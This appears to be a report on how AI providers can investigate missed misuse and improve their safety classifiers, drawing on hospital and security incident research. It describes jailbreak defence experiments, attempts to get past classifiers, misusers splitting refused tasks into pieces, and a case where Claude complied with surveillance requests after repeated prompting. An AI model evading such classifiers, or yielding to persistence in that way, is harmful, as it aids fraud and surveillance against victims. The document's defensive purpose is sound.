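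The study may understate the amount of harm, because reviewers could find only what someone had written in a chart. It also covers only three unusually well-equipped hospitals, but other research is consistent with its findings. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 review in which voluntary reporting found about 4% as many events as trigger-based methods did.

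The trigger tool is better at showing that staff reports miss harm than at comparing hospitals. *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools* (Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues, 2022) reports that published rates of harm vary widely. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in care, but reviewers also disagree about what counts as harm. Charts also tend to lack the explanation a nurse could give in an incident report, so hospitals have reason to keep collecting staff reports even if they use chart reviews to estimate how much harm occurs.

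### From a recorded event to a change

Capturing harm helps future patients only if the hospital does something with what it learns. The inspector general's two studies show how few events got that far:

| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Events that hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
| Captured | 40 | 94 |
| Captured, with enough information about follow-up | 40 | 48 |
| Investigated | 28 | 17 |
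| Led to a change | 5 | 11 |

In the 2025 figures, hospitals investigated 17 of the 48 captured events about which the inspector general had enough information, or 35%. Nothing is known about the other 46 captured events, so the true share of all 94 could be anywhere from 18% to 67%. TechTarget gives the 17 investigations straight after the 94 captured events, so readers could mistake the minimum of 18% for the actual rate.

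Hospitals appear to have investigated a smaller share of captured events in the later study but made changes after a larger share, 23% compared with 13% in the earlier study. This may not be a real trend, because the samples are small and the later study counted measures such as staff training as well as the changes to policy or practice counted in the earlier one.

A low rate of change isn't necessarily a failure. Administrators in the 2012 study said that most of the 35 events that led to no change did not reveal a wider problem. Pressure ulcers, for example, sometimes develop even when a hospital uses special mattresses and turns patients regularly. If managers wrote a new rule after every such case, nurses would soon have more rules than they could follow.

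Hospitals often judged events one at a time. They left 12 of the 40 events uninvestigated because they suspected these were isolated incidents, which is hard to know without comparing them with others. Of the five events that led to a change, three did so through an aggregate review, in which staff looked at many cases together. Five events are far too few to prove that pooling cases works better, but a problem that seems too small to justify a change after one case may become obvious after ten.

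Critics also say that organisations count reports instead of using them. A count alone is a poor measure of safety. *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services*, a 2025 evaluation from South Africa, covered 16 hospitals and clinics that submitted between 0 and 148 reports each in 2023. The facilities differed in size, and hospitals submitted most of the reports, but the facilities with no reports probably still had incidents. Ten of the American administrators also recognised that a rise in reports can mean either that more patients are being harmed or that staff have become better at reporting.

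Outside inspectors don't necessarily correct this. The three organisations that accredited American hospitals told the inspector general that they looked at how hospitals used information about harm, not how they collected it. They sensibly wanted to leave hospitals free to choose their own methods, but an inspector who examines only the results of investigations won't notice events that nobody reported.

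Hospitals also draw criticism for the quality of their remedies. Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026) describes a laboratory that lost three tissue specimens in one day. The hospital's root-cause analysis concluded that the technologist needed retraining. The laboratory director found three problems that retraining would not have fixed: the laboratory was short-staffed, it was working to an artificial deadline, and it had no standard way to tell others about the shortage.

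Consultants pick examples that suit their argument, but researchers have raised similar complaints. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found that root-cause analyses identify many more problems than workable solutions, and that the solutions often lack evidence that they work. The method also suits some events poorly. For example, the causes of a suicide are often uncertain, so naming a root cause may be little more than guesswork.

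Staff may also stop reporting if they never hear what became of their reports. Lean Blog distinguishes fear of punishment from futility, the belief that speaking up changes nothing, and argues that futility explains more of the inspector general's results. This is plausible given how few events led to changes. The table of missed events doesn't list futility as an explanation, but hospital representatives answering an official survey years later may not have known about it or wanted to admit it. Fear is still a problem too, since clinicians in the South African evaluation worried about blame.

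### England's attempt to investigate less and learn more

England has tried to fix several of these problems at once. Its earlier national policy, the Serious Incident Framework, required the National Health Service (NHS) to investigate every incident that met a threshold of seriousness. Staff had 60 working days to complete a comprehensive report on a serious, complex case. The policy's criteria for a serious incident were almost two pages long.

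The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced it. According to *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026), the framework was introduced in August 2022 and became mandatory from autumn 2023 for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. Trusts no longer have to investigate everything above a threshold. National rules still require some investigations, but otherwise trusts can investigate the cases they expect to learn most from and use quicker methods for the rest. Investigators are supposed to look at how tasks, equipment, staffing and the organisation interact, instead of searching for one root cause or person to blame. They also have to involve patients and families.

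Challinor and colleagues tested whether this produces better investigations at one large mental health trust. They compared seven reports drawn at random from 28 written under the old framework with all seven comprehensive reports the trust completed in a later year under the new one. Two researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on eight questions, such as whether the investigators had considered the whole system and avoided blaming people. The average score rose from 1.09 to 1.73. The score for involving the people affected rose most, from 0.86 to the maximum of 2.

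The proposed solutions improved much less. The seven old reports contained 57 and the seven new ones about 135, but most in both groups were administrative controls, which depend on people following instructions and are the weakest category on the researchers' scale. Reminders to follow an existing policy made up 16% of the old solutions and 19% of the new ones, and updates to written procedures rose from 5% to 18%. Only the old reports proposed changes to the physical environment, such as lockers for mobile phones, and these made up only two of the 57 solutions.

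Fourteen reports from one trust aren't enough to show whether the framework works. The trust also wrote a quarter as many comprehensive reports in the later year, so its investigators may have had more time for each one. The researchers rated remedies by type and didn't measure whether patients came to less harm afterwards. Still, the results suggest that better analysis doesn't automatically lead to stronger remedies. Investigators may correctly blame understaffing but recommend another reminder because they can't hire anyone.

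HSSIB's *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*, a review by England's national health safety investigator, found that staff welcomed the new approach but often lacked the training and time to use it. Investigators under time pressure still relied on written statements instead of interviews. Trusts also struggled to coordinate investigations when a patient had been treated by several organisations, so these often covered only part of what had happened. A two-year national evaluation listed by the Health Research Authority and sponsored by the University of Leeds should be a better guide than a comparison at one trust.

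### Which lessons apply to AI misuse?

Hospitals can measure harm much more easily than AI providers can. About a quarter of Medicare patients suffered harm during their stay, so a sample of 770 patients contained hundreds of harmful events. A random sample of 770 chatbot conversations would probably contain no serious misuse, and AI providers also rarely see the harm that misuse causes.

A provider could still use triggers, as long as they point to possible misuse instead of its outcome. One trigger might be a user who is refused a task and then asks for it in smaller pieces. Others might be an account that shares a payment card with a banned one, or a customer's complaint about unexpected charges. Reviewers would then read the account's history to see whether anything was wrong, as nurses do with a patient's chart.

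The triggers would become less useful over time because misusers could learn to avoid them, for example by buying a new payment card. Medical triggers don't have this problem, since a patient can't learn to avoid an abnormal blood test. Clues outside the misuser's control, such as a complaint from the owner of a stolen key, should stay useful for longer. As with classifier scores, the provider would also need to sample some accounts that had set off no trigger.

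Hospital remedies also need some adapting for AI safeguards. Telling human reviewers to be more careful has the same weakness as retraining a nurse, because both depend on busy people remembering what they were told. Retraining a classifier changes the system itself, so the new version applies to every conversation it scores. In that respect it is a stronger remedy than most of those in the English reports. However, its benefit may fade faster than that of a hospital remedy such as a locker for mobile phones, because misusers will look for ways around the classifier and nobody is trying to defeat the locker.

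The finding about definitions applies most directly to AI safeguards, since it doesn't depend on seeing the outcome or on having no adversary. Anthropic's biology classifier let through a researcher's redesign of toxins because the company had built it for a different purpose. A company could call this expected behaviour and leave it out of its records, just as hospital staff leave out known complications. A provider that recorded only the cases that ended in a ban would miss other misuse, just as the hospitals that recorded only serious injuries and deaths missed other harm.

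Reviewing cases together is probably even more valuable for AI providers than for hospitals, because one operation may involve many accounts that look harmless on their own. But providers would also face the same kind of difficulty that the trusts had with patients who moved between organisations. The studio behind the fake dating apps used models from several companies, so any one company investigating it would have seen only part of the operation.

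The hospital evidence is weakest on whether feedback keeps people reporting, but this question is especially important for AI providers. A hospital can train its nurses and tell them to report, whereas many of the people who notice AI misuse don't work for the provider. They are outside researchers, employees of other companies or ordinary users, and they can stop sending tips whenever they decide nobody is reading them.

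## What should a provider record and investigate after a miss?

A provider that learns of a miss can often ban the accounts involved within hours. Finding out why its safeguards failed takes longer, and the facts it needs are scattered across logs, review queues and people's memories. Some of the logs will disappear within weeks, so it helps to gather the facts early, in a single record that someone who wasn't involved could understand a year later.

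### What goes into the record

Suppose that fraudsters use a model to write to people looking for flats, and collect deposits for flats that don't exist. A bank notices its customers' losses and sends the provider some of the messages. The provider finds six accounts that wrote such messages and bans them. Its record of this invented case might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
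| First and last activity | 3 February to 18 April. May have begun earlier, because unflagged text survives only from 17 March | Measure how long the misuse lasted |
| Route of discovery | Bank's tip, 16 April | Learn which sources find what detectors miss |
| Layers passed | Model refused 2 of 310 requests. Fraud classifier: threshold 0.80, median score 0.41, highest 0.83. No account-level monitoring | Locate the failure |
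| Model and product | Versions of the model and classifier; programming interface | Find where else the same gap exists |
| Linked accounts | Six. Four share a payment card; two share only similar instructions | Find the rest of the operation, and users who return |
| Harm | Known: 31 people lost £48,000. Possible: messages to about 900 people | Decide how much effort the case deserves |
| Review decisions | 5 February: reviewer closed the 0.83 flag as "letting agent using templates". 17 April: second reviewer confirmed fraud | Understand why a person's judgement failed |
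| Corrective action | Show reviewers the account's history beside each flag. Owner: head of review tools. Due 30 June; check the effect on 30 September | Make sure that something changes |

The scores help the provider avoid fixing the wrong thing. The median score was 0.41, so a slightly lower threshold would have caught few of the messages. But the classifier flagged one conversation in February, and a reviewer took no action. If the provider recorded only a low classifier score, it might retrain the classifier and never look at its review process.

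The reviewer's reason is useful because the reviewer wrote it down that day. By April, the reviewer would probably remember little about one flag among thousands, and would also know that the flagged activity was fraud. The grounds for linking accounts matter too, since similar instructions are much weaker evidence than a shared payment card.

A provider should record known and possible harm separately, so that the 900 people who may have received a message aren't counted as victims in an annual total. Anthropic also tries to judge "uplift", its term for how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. These fraudsters could have written their messages without a model, though perhaps not to so many people.

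Recording which model was misused lets a provider compare its models, but such comparisons need care. Anthropic reports that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in its September 2026 report involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. Their stronger safeguards may explain this. However, the report covers misuse only through August 2026, and Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists the models that need extra safeguards, includes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only from June. People therefore had less time to misuse these models, and Anthropic had less time to notice.

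### From the low score to the reasons behind it

The immediate cause of a miss is the error that let the misuse through. In the rental case, this was a low score for most of the messages and a wrong decision about the flagged one. An investigation also needs to find the conditions that made those errors likely. Suppose it finds three:

- The classifier's training examples had no label for rental fraud, so it treated the messages as ordinary letting correspondence.
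- The reviewer saw one conversation and not the account's history, in which the same flat appeared in four cities.
- Each reviewer had 300 flags to get through in an eight-hour day, or about a minute and a half for each.

It is harder to show that an item on such a list made a difference than to write the list. AI providers can partly rerun the event if they still have the text, which gives them an advantage over a hospital investigating a patient's fall. The provider could add the February conversation to the ordinary queues of 20 reviewers and show ten of them the account's history as well. If eight of those ten recognise the fraud and only three of the others do, the missing history probably mattered.

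In the 1970s the management scholar Chris Argyris distinguished single-loop learning, in which an organisation only corrects an error, from double-loop learning, in which it also questions the rule or aim behind the error. *Learning from cyber security incidents* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2023) gives the example of an intrusion through unpatched software. Applying the patch is single-loop learning. Double-loop learning also involves asking why the organisation didn't patch in time, and the answer may prevent intrusions through other unpatched software.

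In the rental case, adding a label for rental fraud would be single-loop learning. The provider could also ask why it adds labels for new types of fraud only after victims complain, or why it judges reviewers by how many flags they close. It should add the label right away, because the fraud can continue while the provider considers those questions.

Double-loop learning is hard in practice. Patterson and colleagues observe that its advocates in computer security offer little guidance on how to get an organisation to do it. It also takes time, and it can embarrass the managers who set the rules. A later interview study, *I don't think we're there yet* (Patterson, Nurse and Franqueira, 2024), quotes a practitioner whose organisation had found many unpatched weaknesses. The practitioner saw no need to "thrash the patching people harder" and wanted to review the whole process, but said it was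 hard to find the time.

People can also use a search for deeper causes to get funding for projects they already wanted. Some of the people interviewed had used incidents this way. A manager who has long wanted more reviewers, for example, may blame most misses on a shortage of reviewers. This is another reason to test a suspected condition before spending much on it.

### How often do organisations act on their lessons?

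For their 2023 review, Patterson and colleagues screened 3,986 articles and found only 30 that dealt with how organisations learn from security incidents. Several of the 30 came from the same research projects, and most of the fieldwork was in energy, finance and healthcare. Organisations usually held formal reviews only after major incidents, and often invited only technical staff. Few looked thoroughly for underlying causes. None of the studies reported an organisation measuring whether its changes had worked. One company credited its learning practices with a large drop in incidents, but the study doesn't explain how the drop was measured.

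Between October 2022 and April 2023, Patterson and colleagues interviewed 34 security practitioners from organisations with 450 to more than 200,000 employees. They found much more mature practices than earlier researchers had. But again, none of the practitioners reported that their organisation had deliberately assessed how it learned from incidents. Many pointed out that the same incident had not happened again.

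The lack of a repeat incident is weak evidence that a fix worked, even for intrusions, because a rare event may not recur for years whatever anyone does. It is weaker still for AI misuse, because a provider would also see no repeat if fraudsters had come back and learned to avoid its detectors.

At the organisations in regulated industries such as banking, senior risk committees tracked whether staff had acted on the lessons. At the others, the incident team often issued a report, assigned the tasks and heard no more about them. Even after serious incidents, interest faded once the crisis was over. One practitioner noticed people focusing on deadlines instead of asking whether they had "actually fixed the problem".

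Neither study measured how many lessons organisations acted on. The nearest figures come from *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (Pope and Sillito, 2026), which examined 477 incident reports from Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia. The incidents occurred between 2015 and 2024 and were mostly outages and similar software faults. The reports proposed 1,362 actions, of which 30% had no link to a tracked task or a code change. Engineers may have done some of these anyway, but nobody could easily check.

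The other actions led to 810 public tasks. By spring 2025, engineers had completed 73% of them and abandoned 11%, mostly because circumstances had changed. About 16% were still open. The completion rate was higher than for a comparison sample of Wikimedia's other work, of which engineers completed 62%. It also looks much higher than the rate of follow-through in hospitals, though the figures aren't really comparable.

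But the work was slow. The median task took 68 days to close, compared with 29 days for other work, and a quarter took more than 447 days. The true delay is probably longer, because these figures exclude tasks that were still open. Engineers closed the few emergency tasks in a median of 12 hours, but otherwise higher-priority tasks were not completed faster. Part of the explanation may be that engineers were often still working out what had gone wrong after the official analysis ended.

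A delay of 68 days would be a serious problem for an AI provider. The operator of the virologists' platform regained access to Claude within days of Anthropic's ban. Wikimedia also works in public, where anyone can see an unfinished task, and readers notice when Wikipedia stops working. A company that keeps its misses private faces less outside pressure to complete its follow-up tasks.

Pope and Sillito summarise earlier research that attributes lost follow-up actions to a lack of time, urgency and ownership. The record can help with ownership if it names an owner who has the power to make the change. *SoK* (2026), a review of what influences the response to computer security incidents, lists conflicting priorities between response teams and security managers among the barriers to learning. An AI provider could have the same problem if its investigators own an action that only its classifier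 engineers can carry out.

In *Organisational Learning From Cyber Security Incidents*, Patterson (2025) put recommendations for learning from incidents to more than 20 practitioners in a two-round Delphi study, in which experts give their views again after seeing the group's answers. The practitioners endorsed six recommendations. This is some evidence that the six are practical, since experienced people can recognise impractical advice, but nobody has yet shown that organisations that follow them have fewer incidents.

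### Near misses, hindsight and blame

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't, through luck or because another safeguard worked. If a classifier gives a dangerous request a low score but the model refuses it, the next user may still find a wording that the model accepts. Near misses can also lead to bigger discoveries. Anthropic found the virologists' platform by following up a request that its classifier had blocked.

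Organisations tend to ignore near misses. One practitioner told Patterson and colleagues that an incident that proves less serious than it first looked "won't go into the post-incident process". Several researchers in the 2023 review recommend studying minor incidents, but Patterson and colleagues note that nobody had tested whether this is worthwhile. An AI provider could have thousands of near misses a day, too many to investigate. It could investigate a few at random each month, plus any in which only one safeguard prevented serious harm.

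People who know an outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In April, everyone at the provider knows that the "letting agent" was a fraudster, so the signs in the February conversation look obvious. The reviewer saw them among hundreds of other flags, many of them innocent. An investigator who forgets this will conclude that the reviewer was careless and may stop looking for other causes.

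A provider can guard against hindsight by slipping the old conversation into reviewers' queues, so that they judge it without knowing the outcome. If most of them also close it, carelessness is a poor explanation for the original miss. There seems to be no direct evidence on how much hindsight distorts investigations of AI misuse, but the test takes little enough effort to be worth doing anyway.

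In a blame-free review, managers promise not to punish honest mistakes, so that staff will admit to them. At least 20 of the 34 practitioners interviewed said their organisation had a blame-free culture, but none reported having checked whether this was true. Half of the 34 were heads of security or reported directly to one, and may be the last to hear that their staff are afraid to admit mistakes. The interviews give some support to the idea behind blame-free review, since practitioners said defensiveness and attempts to shift responsibility made it harder to find causes. However, the interviews don't show that removing blame reduces incidents.

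Blame-free review can also weaken accountability. If nobody is ever at fault, a reviewer who closes flags without reading them has little reason to stop, and an executive who halved the review team can call the result a system failure. The promise not to blame people should therefore cover honest mistakes but not recklessness or concealment. It should apply to managers on the same terms, and the record should include their decisions. Even when nobody is blamed for the original mistake, a named person should be responsible for completing the corrective action by a deadline.

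Even staff who trust their managers may worry about the courts. More than half of the practitioners said that fear of legal or regulatory consequences affected how deeply their organisations investigated and what they did afterwards. One said that litigation had had "the most chilling effect" on learning. A victim's lawyer would ask for a detailed record of a miss, so a provider may be tempted to protect itself by leaving out the causes, which would make the record much less useful for preventing another miss.

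### Evidence and privacy

Logs may be deleted before an investigation begins. In the intrusions described earlier, which lasted an average of 393 days, a company that kept logs for the usual 90 days would have lost the records of roughly the first ten months. Mandiant warns that such a company can't identify how the intruder got in. It may also have to assume, and disclose, that the intruder stole everything within reach. Some intruders delete logs, so Mandiant recommends immediately copying logs to central, long-term storage and raising an alarm if logging stops.

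Providers delete chatbot logs on a schedule to protect their customers' privacy, and a user who misuses the chatbot normally can't delete those logs. The retention periods below come from OpenAI's developer documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *How long do you store my data?*, and the list of covered models.

| Service | Ordinary content | Content flagged as misuse |
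|---|---|---|
| OpenAI programming interface, default | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires it |
| OpenAI programming interface, zero data retention | Not kept | Not kept, except images of possible child sexual abuse |
| Anthropic programming interface, default | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Anthropic consumer chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training | Up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
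| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, default | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation |

A provider that keeps flagged content longer than the rest has good evidence of the misuse its classifiers noticed, but soon deletes the evidence of what they missed. If an operation ran for 122 days, the median for espionage in Mandiant's data, a provider that keeps unflagged text for 30 days would have lost three-quarters of that text by the time of discovery. In the rental case, the record goes back to February only because the classifier happened to flag one conversation.

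Providers still have strong reasons to delete text quickly. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and companies paste in contracts and unpublished research. OpenAI compares such conversations to legally privileged ones and wants to keep them private even from its own employees, with exceptions such as threats to someone's life. Stored text can leak, or a court can demand it. If one conversation in a thousand is misuse, a provider that keeps everything stores 999 innocent conversations for each one it might want to investigate.

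Retention is also a legal problem for some businesses. In June 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models, arguing in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Many customers in regulated industries had difficulty using the models under this requirement. Eligible customers can now temporarily use the Fable models with zero data retention, although this leaves investigators no text to read after a miss.

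One option between keeping everything and keeping nothing is to keep only the scores and account details, which take up little space and reveal less than the text. An investigator could then see that an account had scored just under the threshold 200 times. But nobody could find out what the user had asked for, or run an improved classifier on the text.

Providers can also keep the text and restrict who reads it. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, only a small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each access. This preserves the most evidence, but customers have to trust the provider to follow its own rules.

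A provider could also leave the text with the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's stored requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the type and severity of a problem, unless the customer chooses to share the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, but Anthropic soon announced a similar scheme. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company worked on it with more than 100 customers. Automated flags go to the customer's own security team, and no one at Anthropic has to read anything.

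The Next Web objected in August that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim to trace patterns without anyone reading the text, because the technical details were not yet public. OpenAI's documentation now refers to a technical white paper. A more lasting problem is that these schemes depend on an honest customer. A bank has good reason to investigate if a thief is using its stolen key. But if the customer is itself the misuser, or a reseller that profits from misusers, the provider may be able to close the account, but the evidence it needs to understand the miss is held by a customer with reason to withhold it. A provider could at least require customers, by contract, to supply the missing parts of the incident record.

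OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for particular models if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent severe harm. It can then keep and read what its classifiers flag. It has to notify the customer in writing first, which is fair to honest customers, whose own users may be the problem, but a dishonest customer could then stop or move to another provider.

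A provider should suspend its normal deletion schedule for suspect accounts as soon as it has reasonable grounds to investigate them. This affects few people's privacy and can save a lot of evidence. In the rental case, the provider did so on 16 April, the day the bank emailed, and saved everything back to 17 March. If the provider had left the email unread for a month, it would have lost nearly all the unflagged text from before the email arrived.

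## How does a missed case become a better classifier?

By the end of April, the provider in the rental-fraud case has banned six accounts, saved their messages and worked out why it missed them. That stops one group of fraudsters. To catch the next group, the provider has to turn the case into training examples for a new classifier, then check that the classifier detects rental fraud that was not in those examples without flagging many legitimate letting agents.

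### From a case to a label

Someone should confirm that the case was misuse before it is used for training, preferably a second reviewer who reads the accounts' history without knowing the first reviewer's verdict. If an honest agent's messages are mislabeled as misuse, a classifier trained on them will flag other honest agents.

The next step is to find out which layer of safeguards failed. In the rental case, a better classifier would fix the low scores but not the reviewer's decision to close the one flag. Anthropic found a similar mix of failures in three accounts that used Claude to monitor petitioners and dissidents, and it linked those accounts to local police and state security in China. In one account, Claude refused to write a surveillance report but complied after further prompting, which suggests a weakness in the model's training. In another, it complied across many sessions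 and no other safeguard intervened, so the monitoring around the model probably needs work too.

If the classifier is at fault, it needs a label for what it missed. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic creates such labels. Staff write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the classifier should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the list blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry. A language model then writes example requests and replies for every category, and the classifier trains on them. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples.

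A rule for the rental case might block messages that seek deposits for homes the sender doesn't control. It should also explicitly allow ordinary adverts, tenants' complaints and articles that warn people about rental scams. Without these exceptions, the classifier may learn to treat any mention of a deposit as suspicious. To reduce false alarms, Sharma and colleagues substantially expanded the list of permitted content, among other changes.

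Some developers add a written rule without retraining the classifier. *LiSA* (2026) argues that retraining works poorly for safeguards when failures are rare and feedback comes from occasional user reports, so it stores the lessons in a reusable form and leaves the classifier unchanged. The maintainers of *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also mostly refine the written categories instead of retraining. A large provider could reasonably use a written rule as a stopgap while it prepares to retrain the classifier.

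### Learning the kind and not the instance

The provider has 310 requests, most of which follow the same template. A classifier trained only on these might learn the fraudsters' usual phrases. It would then recognise these six accounts but miss the next group, who write differently.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested a way around this problem on what are now old models. They built separate training and test attacks from each of six known families of jailbreak, plus a second test set of altered attacks. The attacks targeted three language models, including GPT-4o, and a separate model screened the incoming requests. The researchers assumed that the provider had seen as little as one successful attack from each family. Another language model wrote 1,000 imitations per family, aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then trained the screening model on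 the originals, the imitations and a collection of ordinary requests, and set its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

After this training, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks from the same families, and by a factor of more than 15 for the altered attacks. Most of the improvement seems to have come from the variety of the imitations. When the researchers trained on the original attacks alone, repeated until the training set was the same size, about 12% of attacks in the two test sets still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after training on the full set of imitations. Another method, in which a model wrote text patterns to search for, also did well on new attacks from the same families, but its performance dropped much more on the altered ones.

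The experiment assumes that the provider has already found the miss, which is the hardest part. The altered attacks were also fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep probing the updated classifier. Jailbreaks have a recognisable form, but the rental messages contain no trick, only a fraudulent purpose. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response where a single failure can cause great harm, so it is better suited to fraud than to weapons.

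How well a classifier generalises also depends on the model it is built from. Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, compared five specialised detectors on the market with general language models that they simply asked whether a request was harmful. The test had 990 plain requests, some of them harmless, and more than 5,000 disguised ones. Some of the results:

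| System | Plain harmful requests caught | Disguised harmful requests caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 78.6% | 89.6% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (specialised) | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% |
| Lakera (specialised) | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% |
| LLM Guard (specialised) | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Prompt Guard (specialised) | 4.9% | 54.5% | 0.6% |

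The headings of the two detection columns in the published table are almost certainly swapped by mistake. The figures match the paper's text and its breakdown by type of harm only if the headings are switched.

LLM Guard caught four-fifths of the disguised requests but almost none of the plain ones. It apparently detected the form of a jailbreak rather than the harm in a request. The comparison is a little unfair, since Meta built Prompt Guard to detect attacks on a model, not harmful subjects. NeMo, the specialised system that did best on plain requests, is itself a general model (GPT-3.5) with elaborate instructions. GPT-4 first labelled the test questions, which may have raised its own score, although people checked the harmful and borderline ones. All the models are now old, and the test covered only single requests. It also left out the large AI companies' in-house classifiers, which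 the researchers couldn't access.

Training also matters. Sharma and colleagues compared their trained classifiers with a larger Claude model that was given only instructions or, in one version, instructions and 32 examples. The trained classifiers blocked more attacks and refused fewer ordinary requests, although they were built from a smaller model. They also improved with more training data and, generally, with more kinds of variation in it. Together, these experiments favour starting from a capable general model and training it on varied examples.

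### Setting the threshold

Before training, the provider should set some cases aside for testing. *Persona Guardrail* keeps all variants from one attack campaign together in either the training set or the test set. If half of the 310 rental messages went into training and half into the test, the classifier would be tested on near-copies of its training messages, and its score would be far too high.

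The provider then chooses a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many settings and kept the one that caught the most attacks while keeping false positives within limits they had set beforehand. Under one limit, refusals on a public collection of ordinary conversations could rise by at most half a percentage point.

An earlier prototype shows why such limits are necessary. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get past it and obtain detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. An estimated 183 people made serious attempts, spending more than 3,000 hours in total, and none got answers to all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's own chat service, too much for it to be released. A later version, trained to block help with chemical weapons, stopped more than 95% of a varied set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers.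 It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, or 19 of the 5,000 sampled.

Even a small rise in the false positive rate matters at scale. For a provider with 10 million conversations a day, a rise of 0.05 percentage points adds 5,000 false flags daily, and a rise of 0.38 points adds 38,000. To review the extra 5,000, the provider needs 17 more reviewers if each gets through 300 flags a day, as in the rental case. If the classifier blocks conversations instead of sending them to review, it interrupts 5,000 more innocent ones each day.

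Later systems refuse much less. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its final version would have refused 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% in 2025. The new design accounts for only part of that drop, because the older type of system refused only 0.073% when the same researchers rebuilt it for their own tests. Compared with that rebuilt system, the new design cut refusals by about a third.

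### Replay, release and permanent tests

The provider can now test the new classifier on real conversations by replaying stored traffic through the old and new versions and having staff read a sample of the conversations that the two versions classify differently. Suppose the new version flags 900 conversations that the old one passed. Reviewers find that 240 are rental fraud, from 35 accounts nobody had suspected, and 660 are innocent. The provider can act on the 35 accounts immediately and use the innocent conversations to make the list of permitted content more precise.

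The team should also read the conversations that only the old version flagged. Suppose there are 400 of these, and 30 are fraud of some other kind. The update then catches 240 new cases but misses 30 that the old version caught, and a team that read only the new flags would not notice the loss.

A replay can only cover stored text, which often goes back about 30 days. Providers can supplement it with a shadow deployment, in which the new classifier scores live traffic without blocking anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a shadow deployment that ran throughout December 2025 and produced the 0.05% figure.

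Whoever proposes an update shouldn't be the one to approve it. In *Persona Guardrail* the proposer can't change the labels, approve the proposal or alter the live policy. Otherwise, an engineer under pressure to fix a miss could relabel a few test cases that the update gets wrong and call it a success.

After release, the rental case becomes a test that every later version has to pass. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes the risk of "catastrophic forgetting", in which training on a new threat makes a classifier worse at detecting old ones. Retraining from scratch on everything avoids this but takes a lot of computation. The paper's solution is to give each threat its own specialist detector and use a router to send each input to the right one. Adding a specialist detector leaves the others unchanged, though the router can presumably make mistakes too.

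Passing the old tests shows that a classifier still detects the old fraud, but not whether it will detect future fraud. The provider therefore also has to watch for recurrence. It can look for new accounts that use the fraudsters' payment card, and ask the bank whether its customers are still losing deposits. The bank's answer is especially useful because it doesn't depend on the classifier.

### Blind spots that training reinforces

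The rental case reached the provider through a bank, but most of a provider's confirmed cases probably come from its own classifiers. A classifier retrained mainly on those cases gets better at detecting the kinds of misuse it could already detect. Researchers who study bail call this the selective labels problem. A court learns whether a defendant would commit another crime only if the judge releases that defendant, so its records contain no such outcomes for people kept in jail. Similarly, a provider learns whether a conversation involved misuse only if somebody reviews it.

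Suppose there are 1,000 cases of fraud. In 600 the user openly describes the scheme, and in 400 the requests read like office work.

| | Openly described | Reads like office work | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cases | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Caught by the old classifier | 480 | 20 | 500 |
| Caught after retraining on those 500 | 570 | 20 | 590 |
| Caught after also training on cases found in other ways | 570 | 200 | 770 |

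After retraining on its own catches, the classifier finds 95% of the openly described fraud but still only 5% of the fraud that resembles office work, for an overall recall of 59%. If the provider tests it on other cases that the old classifier caught, nearly all of them openly described, the measured recall will be about 95%. The provider could reasonably conclude that the classifier works well and would continue to miss 380 cases of office-like fraud.

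The new classifier will be worse if the provider uses unflagged conversations as its examples of harmless use, because those include the 500 cases that the old classifier missed, and the new one would learn to treat them as harmless. Sharma and colleagues avoided this by getting harmless examples from outside contractors rather than from customers' conversations. But contractors may not write like customers, and the later Anthropic team suggests that training data closer to real traffic could produce better classifiers. A provider that wants to use real conversations would first have to search them for missed misuse.

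Training from written rules also partly avoids the problem, because the examples don't depend on what an earlier classifier caught. But the examples may leave out misuse that the rule-writers didn't think of, such as the fake flats that nobody at the rental provider had thought of.

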